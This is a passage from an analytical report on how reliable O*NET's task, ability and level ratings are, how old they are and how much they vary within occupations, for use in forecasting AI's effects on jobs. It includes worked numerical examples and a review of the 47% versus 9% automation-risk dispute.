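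An earlier study for the Social Security Administration, by Gustafson and Rose (2003), found that the scales tended to place anything from medicine, law or science near the top, regardless of difficulty. Some anchors also included danger or urgency that did not make the task harder. One anchor for written comprehension used a manual for repairing missile guidance systems, which may be no harder to read than a dishwasher manual.

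Handel adds, in an assessment he first wrote for the panel, that the steps between anchors are unequal. Explaining tourist attractions and interviewing applicants seem fairly close together, while arguing before the Supreme Court is far from both. Such extreme examples at level 6 also discourage people from using the top of the scale. Across 161 items and 809 occupations, only 81 of 130,249 average ratings were 6.5 or higher, and fewer than 2% reached 5.5. Averages are rarely extreme, which explains some of this, but a scale with so few averages above 5.5 does not distinguish well between demanding occupations.

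A program working group had already revised the questionnaires in 2000, after pretests showed that the anchors confused some respondents. It put the importance question first, used fewer anchors on some scales and moved the remaining anchors to the nearest whole number. This made the scales easier to read but less exact. For example, two anchors that experts had placed at 3.13 and 3.81 would move to 3 and 4, widening the gap from 0.68 to a full point. The panel judged the revisions inadequate and recommended a new study of the scales, including interviews in which respondents explain how they reached their answers.

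Deleting the anchors might not improve O*NET's ratings. In the thesis that found lenient ratings among incumbents, Hollander also had the incumbents and 87 laypeople rate 21 ability items on O*NET's scale, a plain numbered scale and a new format. The plain scale was no better than O*NET's for leniency, accuracy or agreement. The new format reduced leniency and improved agreement compared with O*NET's, so better scales are probably possible, but the study is too small to settle which scale should replace O*NET's. Handel instead wanted specific questions with verifiable answers, such as whether the job uses algebra or calculus.

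#### Why a 4 on one scale may not equal a 4 on another

Experts placed the anchors for each ability separately, so the numbers on different scales aren't linked. A 4 for arm-hand steadiness means about the steadiness needed to thread a needle, while a 4 for speaking means about the speaking skill needed to interview applicants. The scales share no unit, such as years of training, in which these amounts could be equal.

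This affects any calculation that adds or averages levels across abilities. Suppose occupation A has a level of 5 for speaking and 3 for mathematical reasoning, while occupation B has 4 and 4.5. B has the higher total, 8.5 against 8. Now suppose that each step above 4 on the speaking scale is three times as large as each step below it, which is plausible given the Supreme Court anchor. A's speaking level becomes 7 and its total becomes 10, so A overtakes B, even though the raters' answers and the order of the occupations on each scale haven't changed.

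Felten and colleagues' index can have this problem because it uses levels as weights. Comparing occupations on one scale at a time is safer, since all the raters have at least seen the same anchors. A forecaster who must combine scales could repeat the calculation using each occupation's rank on a scale instead of its level. Ranks remove the uneven steps but, like rescaling to equal variance, they magnify the noise in abilities that hardly vary across occupations, such as selective attention.

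Leaving out the level ratings may lose very little information. Handel found that importance and level ratings had an average correlation of 0.92 across occupations. Two members of the panel, Juan Sanchez and the economist David Autor, wrote a dissent reporting correlations from 0.92 for work activities to 0.97 for abilities and knowledge. They wanted O*NET to drop the level scales without waiting for more research. Handel would drop the importance scales instead, because he thinks level is more meaningful in principle, even if O*NET measures it badly.

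Those correlations partly reflect the design of the questionnaire. Respondents who mark an item "not important" skip the level question, and O*NET then counts the level as zero. For example, four occupations might have importance ratings of 1, 3, 4 and 5 and levels of 0, 4, 3 and 4. Among the three with answers to both questions, the correlation is zero, but including the first raises it to 0.85. The 0.92 correlation may therefore overstate how well importance substitutes for level among occupations that all need an ability. Importance is still the better choice for weighting tasks or activities in a forecast, because its meaning doesn't depend on the examples used to define the level scale.

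### Comparing the ratings with other evidence

The simplest external check is to compare the ratings with a separate analysis of the same job. *Call Me Old Fashioned* (2001), a Virginia Tech thesis, found that itemized measures of work behavior matched an external job analysis better than broad, holistic measures. This favors task statements over generalized work activities. However, the thesis also found agreement among raters inadequate for every type of rater and questionnaire it tested, including the itemized ones.

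*The Construct Validity of Task Inventory Ratings* (2000) tested whether task ratings depend on how they are collected. Workers in two jobs rated tasks for importance, time spent, difficulty of learning and the seriousness of errors. Some used relative scales, which compare a task with the rest of the job, and others used absolute scales. Supervisors also gave relative ratings. The sets of ratings corresponded closely on all four dimensions. This is good evidence that the ratings are not just a product of the scale, though the comparison would not reveal a misconception shared by workers and supervisors.

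#### Wages, education and literacy

Handel matched O*NET's ratings to the wages of about 223,000 people in the 2005 Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. The average correlation between ratings and wages was 0.19 for all 239 items and 0.23 for the items with importance and level scales. Items about data and management averaged 0.37, interpersonal items 0.27, and physical items about zero.

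These figures understate how well the ratings track wage differences between occupations. O*NET gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so its ratings can't explain why one bookkeeper earns more than another. The correlation with individual wages equals the correlation with occupations' average wages multiplied by the square root of the share of wage variance that lies between occupations. If that share were 40%, a correlation of 0.37 with individual wages would correspond to nearly 0.6 with average wages.

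Wages are still a weak test of accuracy, because raters who knew only a job's prestige would probably give its cognitive demands a rating that correlated with pay. Some individual results are also odd, since programming skill has a correlation of only 0.27 with wages, compared with 0.38 for near vision and 0.46 for using email. The wage results make it unlikely that the ratings are nonsense, but they can't show whether bookkeeping needs a 3 or a 4 for oral comprehension.

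O*NET's questions about education are easier to check because they use natural units. A forecaster can compare the degree that O*NET lists for an occupation with the degrees its workers hold, allowing for those who are overqualified. Tippins and Hilton also cite LaPolice, Carter and Johnson (2008), who used O*NET's ratings to predict the literacy that occupations require. Predicting literacy is a more demanding test than predicting wages, because literacy is close to what many of the ratings are supposed to measure.

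The panel found other evidence in O*NET's favor. In the field test, the ratings distinguished between occupations and the results were "generally encouraging", although few workers responded. Economists have since used O*NET to compare immigrants and US-born workers with similar education, and found that the US-born workers were more often in occupations that depend on communication and the immigrants more often in physical ones. Ratings that were mostly noise would be unlikely to produce such a sensible pattern. The list of abilities also rests on decades of psychological research, but the panel did not find similar support for many of the skills.

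Sanchez and Autor were more skeptical of the analysts' ratings. They found that a single factor, or common pattern, accounted for 43% of the variance in the 52 ability ratings, and that workers' ratings of activities and working conditions could predict each ability and skill rating, with multiple correlations from 0.65 to 0.98. At the upper end, the analysts' ratings add almost nothing to what workers have already reported. The overlap doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong, because real jobs may bundle abilities together, but a forecast still shouldn't depend on fine distinctions, such as the difference between an occupation's scores for deductive and inductive reasoning.

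#### Predicting job performance

Employers who test applicants can check importance ratings another way. If workers rate attention to detail as important in a job, a test of attention to detail should predict performance there better than a test of a trait they rate as unimportant. Weekley and colleagues made this comparison using 48 validation studies and found correlations of about 0.5 in three of four samples. People who reported knowing the job extremely well gave some of the most accurate ratings.

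A correlation of 0.5 means the importance ratings account for a quarter of the variation in how well the tests predict performance. The true relationship is probably stronger, because each test's predictive value is an estimate. If half of the variation in those estimates were sampling error, the corrected correlation would be 0.5/√0.5, about 0.71. This is some of the best evidence that importance ratings measure something real, but it applies to ratings of traits, and no one can run the same check on a task such as matching invoices with order forms.

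#### The Occupational Requirements Survey

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Requirements Survey is a better benchmark for physical demands and working conditions. The Bureau runs it for the Social Security Administration, which needs the information for disability claims and had found O*NET unsuitable. The Bureau's trained interviewers ask employers what a job requires and, where they can, record the answers in concrete units, such as pounds lifted or the proportion of the day spent standing.

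O*NET asks workers about some of the same things as the Bureau's survey, but in looser terms, such as whether they sit "about half the time". If the Bureau's survey found that clerks sit for 80% of the day, an O*NET average near "less than half the time" would clearly be wrong. An average near "more than half the time" would fit, but it would fit 60% equally well. The comparison can therefore reveal large errors but can't confirm small differences.

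The Bureau's survey is also an imperfect standard. Its field economists normally interview an employer's representative instead of watching the work, and a manager may describe the job as the company designed it. The survey also reports what a job requires, which may differ from what workers do. It has no ratings for O*NET's task statements, so forecasters can't use it to validate the weights in a task-based forecast. It is most useful for forecasts about robots or other physical automation, and for checking O*NET's education requirements.

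The table shows how the main kinds of item do on these tests. It covers only whether a rating was accurate when workers or analysts gave it, so even an accurate rating may now be out of date.

| Kind of item | Planted items or a change of wording | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether workers do a task | Passes for core tasks; false claims inflate the figures for rare ones | No broad check, though observers could make one |
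| Task importance | Passes in two jobs, where different scales gave similar answers | No direct check |
| Time spent on a task | Passes the same test in the same two jobs; O*NET asks about frequency instead | No direct check, though work records could provide one |
| Importance of broad work activities | Doubtful, since broad wording raises ratings | Plausible correlations with wages; holistic measures match outside analyses less well than itemized ones |
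| Importance of abilities and skills | Doubtful when workers rate themselves; analysts avoid that problem | Plausible correlations with wages, and some success in predicting literacy requirements |
| Importance of personality traits | Not tested in these studies | Passes in three of four samples against the predictive value of tests |
| Level ratings | A plain scale did no better than O*NET's, but a new format did | Plausible correlations with wages; nothing shows that equal numbers on different scales mean equal demands |
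| Physical demands and education | Not tested in these studies | Easiest to check, because other surveys use concrete units |

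## Checking how old the ratings are and what the task lists omit

A rating that was accurate when workers gave it may no longer be accurate. O*NET release 31.0 came out in August 2026, but at least half of its occupations have task ratings published before August 2023, and at least 78 have ratings from 2018 or earlier. The task lists also leave out some of the work people do, including some of the help they give their colleagues.

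### How tasks get onto the list

Under O*NET's procedures, task writers use mainly online sources to research an occupation, revise its existing task statements and write new ones. This is quicker and cheaper than surveying workers. Workers and occupation experts can then suggest missing tasks. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised process for deciding which suggestions should become new tasks.

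O*NET calls the results emerging tasks and keeps them in a separate file, which in release 29.2 gives each task a date and marks it as new or a revision. Editors' suggestions added headlines to the kinds of text that editors write. Proofreaders' suggestions produced a new task, "Check the facts of stories using the internet", as late as July 2016. The file has no importance, relevance or frequency ratings, so a forecast that weights tasks by those ratings can't include an emerging task until a later survey rates it, which may take years.

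Some additions no longer depend on workers' suggestions. For release 29.3, O*NET used AI and subject experts to identify drone-related tasks for 55 occupations.

O*NET can also drop tasks from its list when the work hasn't changed. The higher minimum relevance in release 29.0 affected 466 statements in 228 occupations that had no new survey data that year. Suppose an occupation has 22 tasks and 8 of them (36%) appear in Handa and colleagues' conversation data. If O*NET drops two rare tasks that don't appear there, the fraction rises to 40%, although neither the job nor anyone's use of AI has changed.

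### How long O*NET takes to renew its ratings

Each release replaces the ratings of some occupations and repeats the old ones for the rest. If O*NET has $N$ occupations and renews $u$ of them a year, a full round takes

$$T=\frac{N}{u}$$

years. Burgoyne and Reeder's last ten analyst cycles produced 965 occupation ratings, or about 97 a cycle. The updates that O*NET lists for its August releases from 2016 to 2025 add up to the same 965, so a cycle takes about a year. At that rate, renewing roughly 900 occupations takes a little over nine years.

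The average age of the ratings also depends on the order in which O*NET renews them. If it always renewed the oldest ratings first, the average age would be about half of $T$, or less than five years. If it chose occupations at random, the average would be about $T$. The current survey plan gives priority to occupations with older data but also to new and changing ones, so the average is probably between these two values.

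The table shows how recent the task ratings in release 31.0 could be, based on the release notes. The percentages rest on the assumption that O*NET renewed no occupation twice between 2019 and 2026. Any repeats would make the true percentages lower.

| August release | Occupations with new task ratings | Largest possible share of the 911 with ratings at least this recent |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 205 | 23% |
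| 2025 | 78 | 31% |
| 2024 | 80 | 40% |
| 2023 | 90 | 50% |
| 2022 | 80 | 59% |
| 2021 | 100 | 69% |
| 2020 | 100 | 80% |
| 2019 | 100 | 91% |

Even on this assumption, the median occupation's task ratings date from August 2022. At the 2026 pace of 205 a year, a full round of renewals would take under four and a half years, compared with nearly 12 at the 2025 pace.

O*NET dates every task rating, so forecasters can find the ratings' ages in the current file. It makes sense to weight these ages by employment, since old ratings for 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks matter more than old ratings for a small occupation. The dates show when O*NET updated the data, and workers gave their answers somewhat earlier, so a rating dated August 2023 may rest partly on answers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

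The age of the data varies a lot, even among occupations that work mainly with text or code, where language models are most useful. In release 29.2, the emerging tasks are dated July 2016 for proofreaders, July 2017 for editors and August 2023 for computer systems analysts. These dates suggest when O*NET last surveyed each occupation, though releases 30.0 and 31.0 may have updated some of them. The example records for survey researchers in O*NET's *Task Statements* are more recent, dated August 2025 and based on 26 respondents.

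The wording of a task is a poor guide to how old its rating is. The first task listed for *Computer Programmers* in O*NET, with an importance score of 86, is to write and review programs "using workflow chart and diagram". Programmers could have rated this task recently, even though its wording sounds old.

### Task lists from before and after AI

Newer ratings aren't always better for an AI forecast. Suppose a proofreader spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week marking errors and 10 hours discussing changes with writers, and only the marking is exposed to AI. Weighted by time, the job's exposure is 75%. AI then halves the time needed for marking, and the proofreader spends the hours saved with writers. In a new survey, exposure would be 38%.

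The second score is low because AI has already taken over much of the proofreading, but someone who saw only that score might conclude that AI poses little threat to proofreaders. This error would be particularly damaging in a study of whether exposed occupations lost jobs after 2022, because the occupations that AI had changed most could be classified as low-exposure.

Layoffs can have the same effect on the ratings. If employers dismiss the proofreaders who only mark errors, the average share of time that proofreaders spend with writers rises, even if the remaining proofreaders' jobs haven't changed.

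For a study of AI's effects since 2022, the best task list is the last one from before workers used AI. Release 27.0, from August 2022, is a sensible choice because all its ratings predate ChatGPT. Many of them are much older, so they also don't reflect changes unrelated to language models, such as the spread of remote work after 2020. The latest release is better for forecasting what AI will do next, because the forecast should start from the current division of work. Measuring how AI has changed tasks requires surveys from before and after workers began using it, with the same questions and the same kind of rater.

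Release 31.0 isn't well suited to any of these uses because it mixes ratings from before and after the arrival of AI chatbots. If proofreaders' ratings still date from 2016, comparing their exposure with that of survey researchers uses pre-chatbot ratings for one occupation and post-chatbot ratings for the other. A forecaster could split the occupations by rating date and check whether the ranking within each group resembles the overall ranking.

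### Why differences between releases can mislead

It is usually a mistake to treat differences between an old O*NET release and a new one as changes in the work, because O*NET has changed its methods so often. The table lists some of the method changes that could produce a false trend.

| Change | When | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' ratings began to replace analysts' ratings | Release 5.0, April 2003 | Jobs becoming more or less demanding |
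| Skills data updated for 853 occupations at once | Release 15.0, June 2010 | A sudden shift in skills across the economy |
| New occupational classification | Release 25.1 | Occupations changing their activities or abilities |
| Higher minimum relevance | Release 29.0 | Rare tasks disappearing |
| New anchors for levels of knowledge and work activities | Questionnaires from October 2024 | Required levels rising or falling |

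The new anchors also affect comparisons within the current release. O*NET now uses only low, moderate and high anchor points for these level scales, and release 31.0 combines answers given on the old scales with answers given on the new ones. Two occupations could have different levels for the same activity partly because their workers saw different anchors.

Using more occupation experts also changes who provides the ratings, so an occupation's average rating may change even if the job has not.

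#### Ratings carried over from other occupations

When O*NET adopted a new classification in release 25.1, some occupations had no survey data of their own. For 53 of them, O*NET used data from one or more predecessor occupations to rate abilities, skills, work activities and similar items, and listed the data source as "Analyst - Transition". If two merged occupations had importance ratings of 2 and 4 for an activity, a simple average would give the new occupation a 3, even if nobody in either occupation would have chosen 3.

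O*NET has since replaced most of these ratings. The number of occupations with data from workers or experts rose from 821 in release 25.1 to 912 in release 31.0, out of about 923. For the 53 occupations, comparing the two releases mostly means comparing an average of old occupations with the first survey of a new one, so forecasters should leave them out of any study of change.

The new classification also affects simple counts. O*NET had 19,695 task statements in release 24.2, about 5% more than it has now, but the earlier classification also had more occupations, with 974 in O*NET's data collection plan. The average list still has about 20 tasks, so the drop in the total isn't evidence that jobs have become simpler.

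Between O*NET releases 30.1 and 30.3, from December 2025 to May 2026, the number of occupations with "in demand" software fell from 495 to 285, while the number of links between occupations and software stayed at a little over 2,400. The drop more likely reflects a change in how O*NET selects or assigns the links than a loss of employer interest in software in 210 occupations within five months.

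#### Changes that the average hides

Ratings carried over from earlier releases can also hide real change. Only 205 of 911 occupations received new task ratings in release 31.0. If the importance of using computers had risen by 0.4 points in every occupation, and the new ratings captured the whole rise, the database average would increase by only 0.09 points (0.4 × 205/911). In release 30.0, where 78 occupations received new ratings, it would have increased by 0.03.

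A fair comparison uses only occupations that O*NET surveyed both times, with the same classification, type of rater, scale and, for tasks, wording. O*NET's *Appendix 5. Historical Summary of Database Content Changes* helps identify suitable releases because it marks updates from the data collection program with a U and other edits with a C. For example, the knowledge, skills and abilities files have a C for release 25.1 and a U for 26.0. Even after these checks, a small difference may be only sampling error.

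### What changes faster than the task ratings

Software skills and job titles are much more current than the ratings because O*NET updates them from job postings. In February 2026 it updated the job titles of 635 occupations. The software data can show that workers in an occupation have started using a new tool, but not how much time the tool saves or which tasks it has changed.

*Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate Labor Market Data* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) uses job advertisements to track O*NET's categories month by month over the past decade. The data cover occupations, industries and states, and come from the National Labor Exchange, a large collection of online vacancies. Applying the same language-processing tools throughout avoids the gaps of several years between O*NET surveys. But the results show what employers ask for,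 which can change before the work does or without the work changing.

In September 2026, O*NET announced that it would expand its list of working conditions from 57 to 81, including remote work, digital collaboration and electronic monitoring of performance. The new conditions will appear in a future release, so they can't provide a pre-AI baseline.

### Work outside the formal tasks

A task list can be up to date and still leave out much of what people do. Putka and colleagues criticize AI forecasts for focusing on formal tasks and ignoring contextual performance, psychologists' term for behavior that keeps an organization running, such as helping colleagues. They expect AI to affect this work less than formal tasks, so they think existing studies may have overstated AI's ability to automate or assist with jobs.

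Workers' suggestions support the first part of this criticism. In the emerging tasks file, mathematicians added mentoring others on mathematical techniques, one group of university teachers added mentoring other faculty members, and door-to-door sales workers added training new recruits. These tasks aren't unusual, but they were missing from the lists the workers received.

It is less clear that the missing work is hard for AI. Paralegals added managing attorneys' calendars, survey and office workers might spend hours on email that no statement mentions, and court reporters added secretarial tasks. If $m$ is the share of working time missing from the list, the occupation's true exposure is

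$$E=(1-m)E_L+mE_U$$

where $E_L$ is the exposure of the listed work and $E_U$ is the exposure of the unlisted work. Suppose the listed work is 60% exposed and a fifth of working time is unlisted. If the unlisted work is mostly mentoring and is 30% exposed, the true figure is 54%. If it is mostly scheduling and email and is 90% exposed, the true figure is 66%. Putka and colleagues may be right about the direction of the error, but they offer no measurement of it.

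The 25% relevance rule also causes omissions. Suppose an occupation has ten minor tasks, each done by a different 20% of its workers. O*NET would drop all ten because each falls below 25%, even though the average worker does two of them.

O*NET's work activity ratings cover some of the work that its task lists omit. For example, bookkeeping clerks rate establishing and maintaining interpersonal relationships as an important part of their job, with a score of 74. A forecast that uses only task statements leaves out that rating, so it is useful to compare its results with those of a version based on work activities.

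Putka and colleagues also note that tasks depend on one another, a problem that adding the missing tasks wouldn't solve. A bookkeeper who enters invoices by hand may notice that a supplier has charged twice. If software enters the invoices, someone may have to check for duplicate charges separately, and a weighted average of task scores doesn't include that extra work. Yu makes a similar point about the checking, repair and coordination that new AI systems can require. A task list from before AI can't include this work, so a forecaster who uses one to estimate time savings should subtract an allowance for it.

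## Checking whether one average fits every worker and country

Even a complete and current task list describes the average worker in an occupation, and in some occupations few workers are close to that average. According to Putka and colleagues, O*NET's roughly 900 occupations cover more than 57,000 jobs, or about 60 each. One bookkeeping clerk may run the accounts, payroll and petty cash of a plumbing firm with five employees, while another matches invoices with orders all day at a hospital group. A forecast that uses O*NET gives both clerks the same exposure score.

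O*NET publishes little about how much the workers in an occupation differ. It has no separate averages for small firms, recent hires or any other subgroup. It gives the percentage of workers who chose each answer only for questions with answer categories, such as how often they do a task.

For other ratings that have a standard error, multiplying it by the square root of the number of respondents gives a rough standard deviation. When 28 laboratory technologists rated the importance of knowing about law and government, their average rating had a standard error of 0.2879, which implies a standard deviation of 1.52. Picking answers at random from the five-point scale would give a standard deviation of about 1.41, so unequal survey weights have probably inflated the figure. If the weights doubled the variance of the average, the standard deviation would be about 1.1, which is still large.

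### Real differences and rating errors

Suppose one clerk rates invoices 5 and payroll 2, and a colleague rates them 2 and 5. Both tasks average 3.5. The clerks may have divided the work between them, or one of them may have misread the questionnaire. Studies that split the variance of ratings start from a model like this one:

$$x_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+c_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is worker $i$'s rating of item $j$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $a_i$ is the worker's tendency to rate everything high or low, and $b_j$ is how important workers in general consider the item. The disputed terms are $c_{ij}$, a lasting difference between this worker's view of the item and everyone else's, and $e_{ij}$, which is error. If each worker rates each item once, the data give only the sum $c_{ij} + e_{ij}$.

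If the same clerks gave the same answers a month later, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation for their disagreement, though a clerk can make the same mistake about her job both times. Few studies have repeat answers, so researchers usually check whether disagreement follows a pattern that error alone wouldn't produce.

Dierdorff and Morgeson (2007), in *Consensus in work role requirements*, examined ratings from more than 20,000 workers in 98 occupations. Workers agreed most about specific tasks, less about broader responsibilities and least about personal traits. *Effects of descriptor specificity and observability on incumbent work analysis ratings* (2009) analyzed ratings from 47,137 workers in over 300 occupations and found that raters' idiosyncrasies accounted for more of the variance in importance ratings when items were vague and hard to observe. The added disagreement looks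 like error, because real differences between jobs should have caused the most disagreement about tasks. Two clerks can easily have different tasks, but their jobs probably call for similar dependability.

Dierdorff and Morgeson also found evidence that some disagreement reflects real differences in how people do the same job. Agreement varied with how much workers depended on one another, how much autonomy they had and how routine the work was. People who can choose how to do a job will often choose differently, while carelessness has no obvious connection with autonomy. In one study, assistant public defenders in the same jurisdiction, with similar cases and the same boss, approached the job very differently depending on their earlier experience.

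Lievens, Sanchez and colleagues (2010), in *Lack of Consensus among Competency Ratings of the Same Occupation*, tested how closely workers in the same occupation agree. In the study, 192 workers in 64 occupations rated how important competencies, such as leading and supervising, were to success in their job. The reliability of these ratings averaged 0.67 but ranged from 0.18 to 0.95 across occupations. Workers agreed more where the job involved equipment or direct contact with the public, and less where it involved complex information. Autonomy, interdependence and routine made no detectable difference to agreement in this study.

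The abstract reports that features of the work can explain 25% of the variation between occupations in how much their workers agree. This figure does not measure how much of the disagreement is real. With only three workers per occupation, some of the remaining 75% must be chance. The pattern still complicates AI forecasts, because language models are most useful in jobs full of complex information, and an average may describe workers in those jobs least well.

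*Modeling Error Variance in Job Specification Ratings* (Van Iddekinge, Putka and colleagues, 2005) is the main counterexample. The researchers collected ratings of knowledge, skills and similar requirements from 381 people at three levels in five organizations. The raters' organization, position and demographic characteristics didn't explain why they ordered the requirements differently. That leaves error or unmeasured individual differences as possible explanations.

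Workers' experience can affect both what they do and how they rate it. Morgeson, Spitzmuller and colleagues (2016), in *Pay Attention! The Liabilities of Respondent Experience and Carelessness*, cite research in which stockbrokers with different amounts of experience divided their time differently. In their own sample of managers, those with more experience of the tasks gave overall ratings that matched their detailed ratings less closely. If new and long-serving clerks disagree about the importance of keeping records, they may do different work, or the long-serving clerks may be worse at summarising their work.

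### Differences that predict wages

A better test is whether the differences predict something outside the questionnaire, such as wages, since random noise in the answers wouldn't. In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2013) asked a representative sample of American workers about their own jobs, then checked whether people in the same occupation who reported different tasks earned different wages.

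Most of the questions were concrete. The "abstract" scale combined the length of the longest document workers typically read on the job, how often they used mathematics at high school level or above, how often they solved problems that took at least 30 minutes, and how much of the day they spent managing others. The "routine" scale combined time spent on short, repetitive tasks with a lack of face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or students. The "manual" scale was the share of the day spent on physical tasks. The main analysis covers 1,333 workers in 241 occupations.

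| Scale | Variance within occupations | Adjusted for small samples | Correlation with O*NET, individual workers | Correlation with O*NET, occupation averages | Wage difference within an occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 47% | 57% | 0.47 | 0.65 | +7% |
| Routine | 52% | 64% | 0.33 | 0.48 | −3% (not significant) |
| Manual | 38% | 46% | 0.50 | 0.63 | −14% |

The first column of percentages is calculated from Autor and Handel's published correlations between task scales and occupation. With five or six workers per occupation, averages differ by chance, which biases these within-occupation shares downward. About 18% of the variance would appear to lie between occupations even if occupation had no effect on tasks. The second column makes the usual correction, multiplying the within-occupation share by 1,332/1,092.

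Errors in the answers have the opposite effect, because they count as differences within occupations. If error made up 30% of the total variance in the abstract scale, then (57 − 30)/70, or 39%, of the real variance would be within occupations. The true share is uncertain but very unlikely to be small.

The wage column compares workers in the same occupation who are one standard deviation apart on a scale, holding the other two scales constant. The abstract and manual results hold after Autor and Handel also control for education, experience, sex, race and language. They acknowledge that an unmeasured quality, such as confidence, might both raise a person's pay and affect how they describe their job, but they doubt that it explains much. Workers' own answers still predicted wages when the analysis included O*NET's scores.

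The correlations with O*NET may be the most worrying figures in the table for a forecaster. Squaring the correlations for individual workers shows that O*NET's scores account for 22% of the variation among workers in abstract work, 11% in routine work and 25% in manual work. The two sources use somewhat different questions, so they could not have matched perfectly.

Task scores within an occupation also differ by interview language and sex. Compared with otherwise similar people in the same occupation, workers interviewed in Spanish scored 0.61 standard deviations lower on abstract tasks and 0.54 higher on routine tasks, and women scored 0.15 higher on routine tasks. Forecasts of AI's effects by sex or language miss these differences if they rely on occupation averages.

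### Averages and thresholds

An average is good enough for estimating the total share of working time exposed to AI, provided that it is right and the clerks work similar hours, because the differences between clerks then cancel out. They don't cancel out when a forecaster counts the workers whose exposed share is above a threshold, which is 70% in this invented example.

| Occupation | Exposure of its ten workers | Average | Workers above 70% |
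|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five at 45%, five at 55% | 50% | 0% |
| B | Five at 10%, five at 90% | 50% | 50% |

A forecast from occupation averages would report nobody at high risk in either occupation.

Switching to data on individual workers can raise or lower the total share of workers counted as highly exposed. Suppose the threshold is 70% and exposure within each occupation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. In an occupation that averages 75%, about 63% of workers are above the threshold, but using the average counts all of them. In one that averages 65%, about 37% are above it, but using the average counts none. If half of all workers are in each occupation, both methods give a total of 50%. Variation within occupations therefore can't by itself explain why one method gives a much smaller total than another.

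### From 47% to 9%

The best-known dispute over this problem began with *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2017. In it, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. With the help of machine-learning experts, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET variables, including originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and applied it to 702 occupations. They counted every worker in an occupation as high-risk if the occupation's predicted probability of automation was above 70%.

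Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, they used its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which workers describe what they do. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to American respondents, estimated how the probabilities related to each person's tasks and characteristics, and used the result to predict each worker's risk of automation. Only 9% of US workers had a predicted risk above 70%. The average share across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, with countries ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

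The 47% and 9% estimates differ in more than their treatment of occupations, although newspapers often presented the second as a correction of the first. In a 2017 follow-up, Arntz and her coauthors applied both approaches to the same American survey. Predictions for occupations gave 38%, and predictions for individual workers gave 9%. The drop from 47% to 38% therefore came from changes such as the sample and the occupational codes, and the drop from 38% to 9% came from the switch to predictions for individual workers.

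Not all of those 29 points reflect real variation in tasks. Regression predictions are less spread out than the values they predict, so fewer of them reach a high threshold. Suppose half of all workers have a Frey and Osborne probability of 90% and half have 10%, which gives a standard deviation of 40 points. If survey answers explain a quarter of the variance, the predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the predictions also form two equal groups, they are 70% and 30%, so nobody is above the 70% threshold. The high-risk share would fall from 50% to zero because the survey answers were weak predictors, even if workers within each occupation did identical work.

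Later estimates showed how much such choices matter. In 2017 the accountancy firm PwC analyzed the same international survey with its own algorithm and more information about each job, and put 38% of US jobs at high risk. This figure matches the occupation-based one only by coincidence. For the OECD, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018) went back to Frey and Osborne's 70 labels instead of their predicted probabilities, and used detailed Canadian data to connect the labels to workers' tasks. They found 14% of jobs at high risk across 32 countries and about 10% in the United States. Another 32% of jobs across the 32 countries had a risk of 50% to 70%.

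Arntz and her coauthors were right that occupation averages can't support a count of high-risk workers. But their 9% estimate depends too heavily on the model to measure how much variation within occupations matters. None of these estimates is a useful forecast now. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, points out that the experts who assigned the 70 labels assumed AI would remain unable to do creative, social and analytical work. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) reports that Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, compared with 0.42 for Eloundou and colleagues' scores, so the older scores tend to be higher for lower-paid workers and the newer ones for higher-paid workers.

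### Using American ratings in other countries

Most countries have no equivalent of O*NET, so researchers often apply its ratings abroad. The ILO calls this imperfect, because the tasks behind a job title vary with a country's economic structure, its workers' education and how much of its employment is informal. A bookkeeper in a small firm that keeps paper ledgers has much less work that a language model could help with than the average American bookkeeper.

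Researchers first have to convert American occupation codes to another system, usually the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), and the categories don't match exactly. ISCO groups bookkeepers with accounting associate professionals and puts accounts clerks in a separate clerical group, while O*NET has a single set of ratings for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Converting the ratings gives both ISCO groups the same numbers, even though ISCO separates them by skill level.

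When an ISCO group combines several American occupations, its score depends on how they are weighted. Suppose a group contains two occupations with exposure of 80% and 40%. If the first has three times as many workers in the United States, the group's score is 70%. In a country with the reverse proportions, it should be 50%, even if each occupation involves the same tasks there. Applying American weights to another country therefore assumes the same mix of jobs as well as the same work in each job. Some researchers instead match occupations by the similarity of their written descriptions, which avoids some arbitrary pairings but can't show whether the work is the same.

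The ILO's index starts from tasks under ISCO codes. Its 2025 version drew on Poland's national classification, which lists nearly 30,000 tasks, and combined AI predictions with a survey of workers and expert review. This avoids converting from American codes, but it still uses one country's task list to represent many others.

If an occupation has the same exposure score everywhere, comparisons between countries reflect only differences in which occupations people have. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report high exposure for 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones. The real gap could be wider if clerks in poorer countries also do less of their work on computers.

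Surveys of workers suggest that the tasks in an occupation differ between countries. Piotr Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) adapted Felten and colleagues' AI exposure index to individual answers from PIAAC and similar surveys, and used statistical predictions for countries without a survey. Workers in low-income countries were about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than workers in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupations did different tasks. The predicted figures are less certain, and the ILO warns that some of the surveys are out of date. The result is still good evidence against applying American scores unchanged in a low-income country, but weaker evidence against using them in a country like Canada, where work is probably more similar.

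Autor and Handel found that even in the United States, O*NET's scores correlated at only 0.48 to 0.65 with occupation averages from another survey of workers. Small samples in that survey lowered the correlations, but forecasters have no reason to expect a closer match abroad.

### Worker surveys and job advertisements

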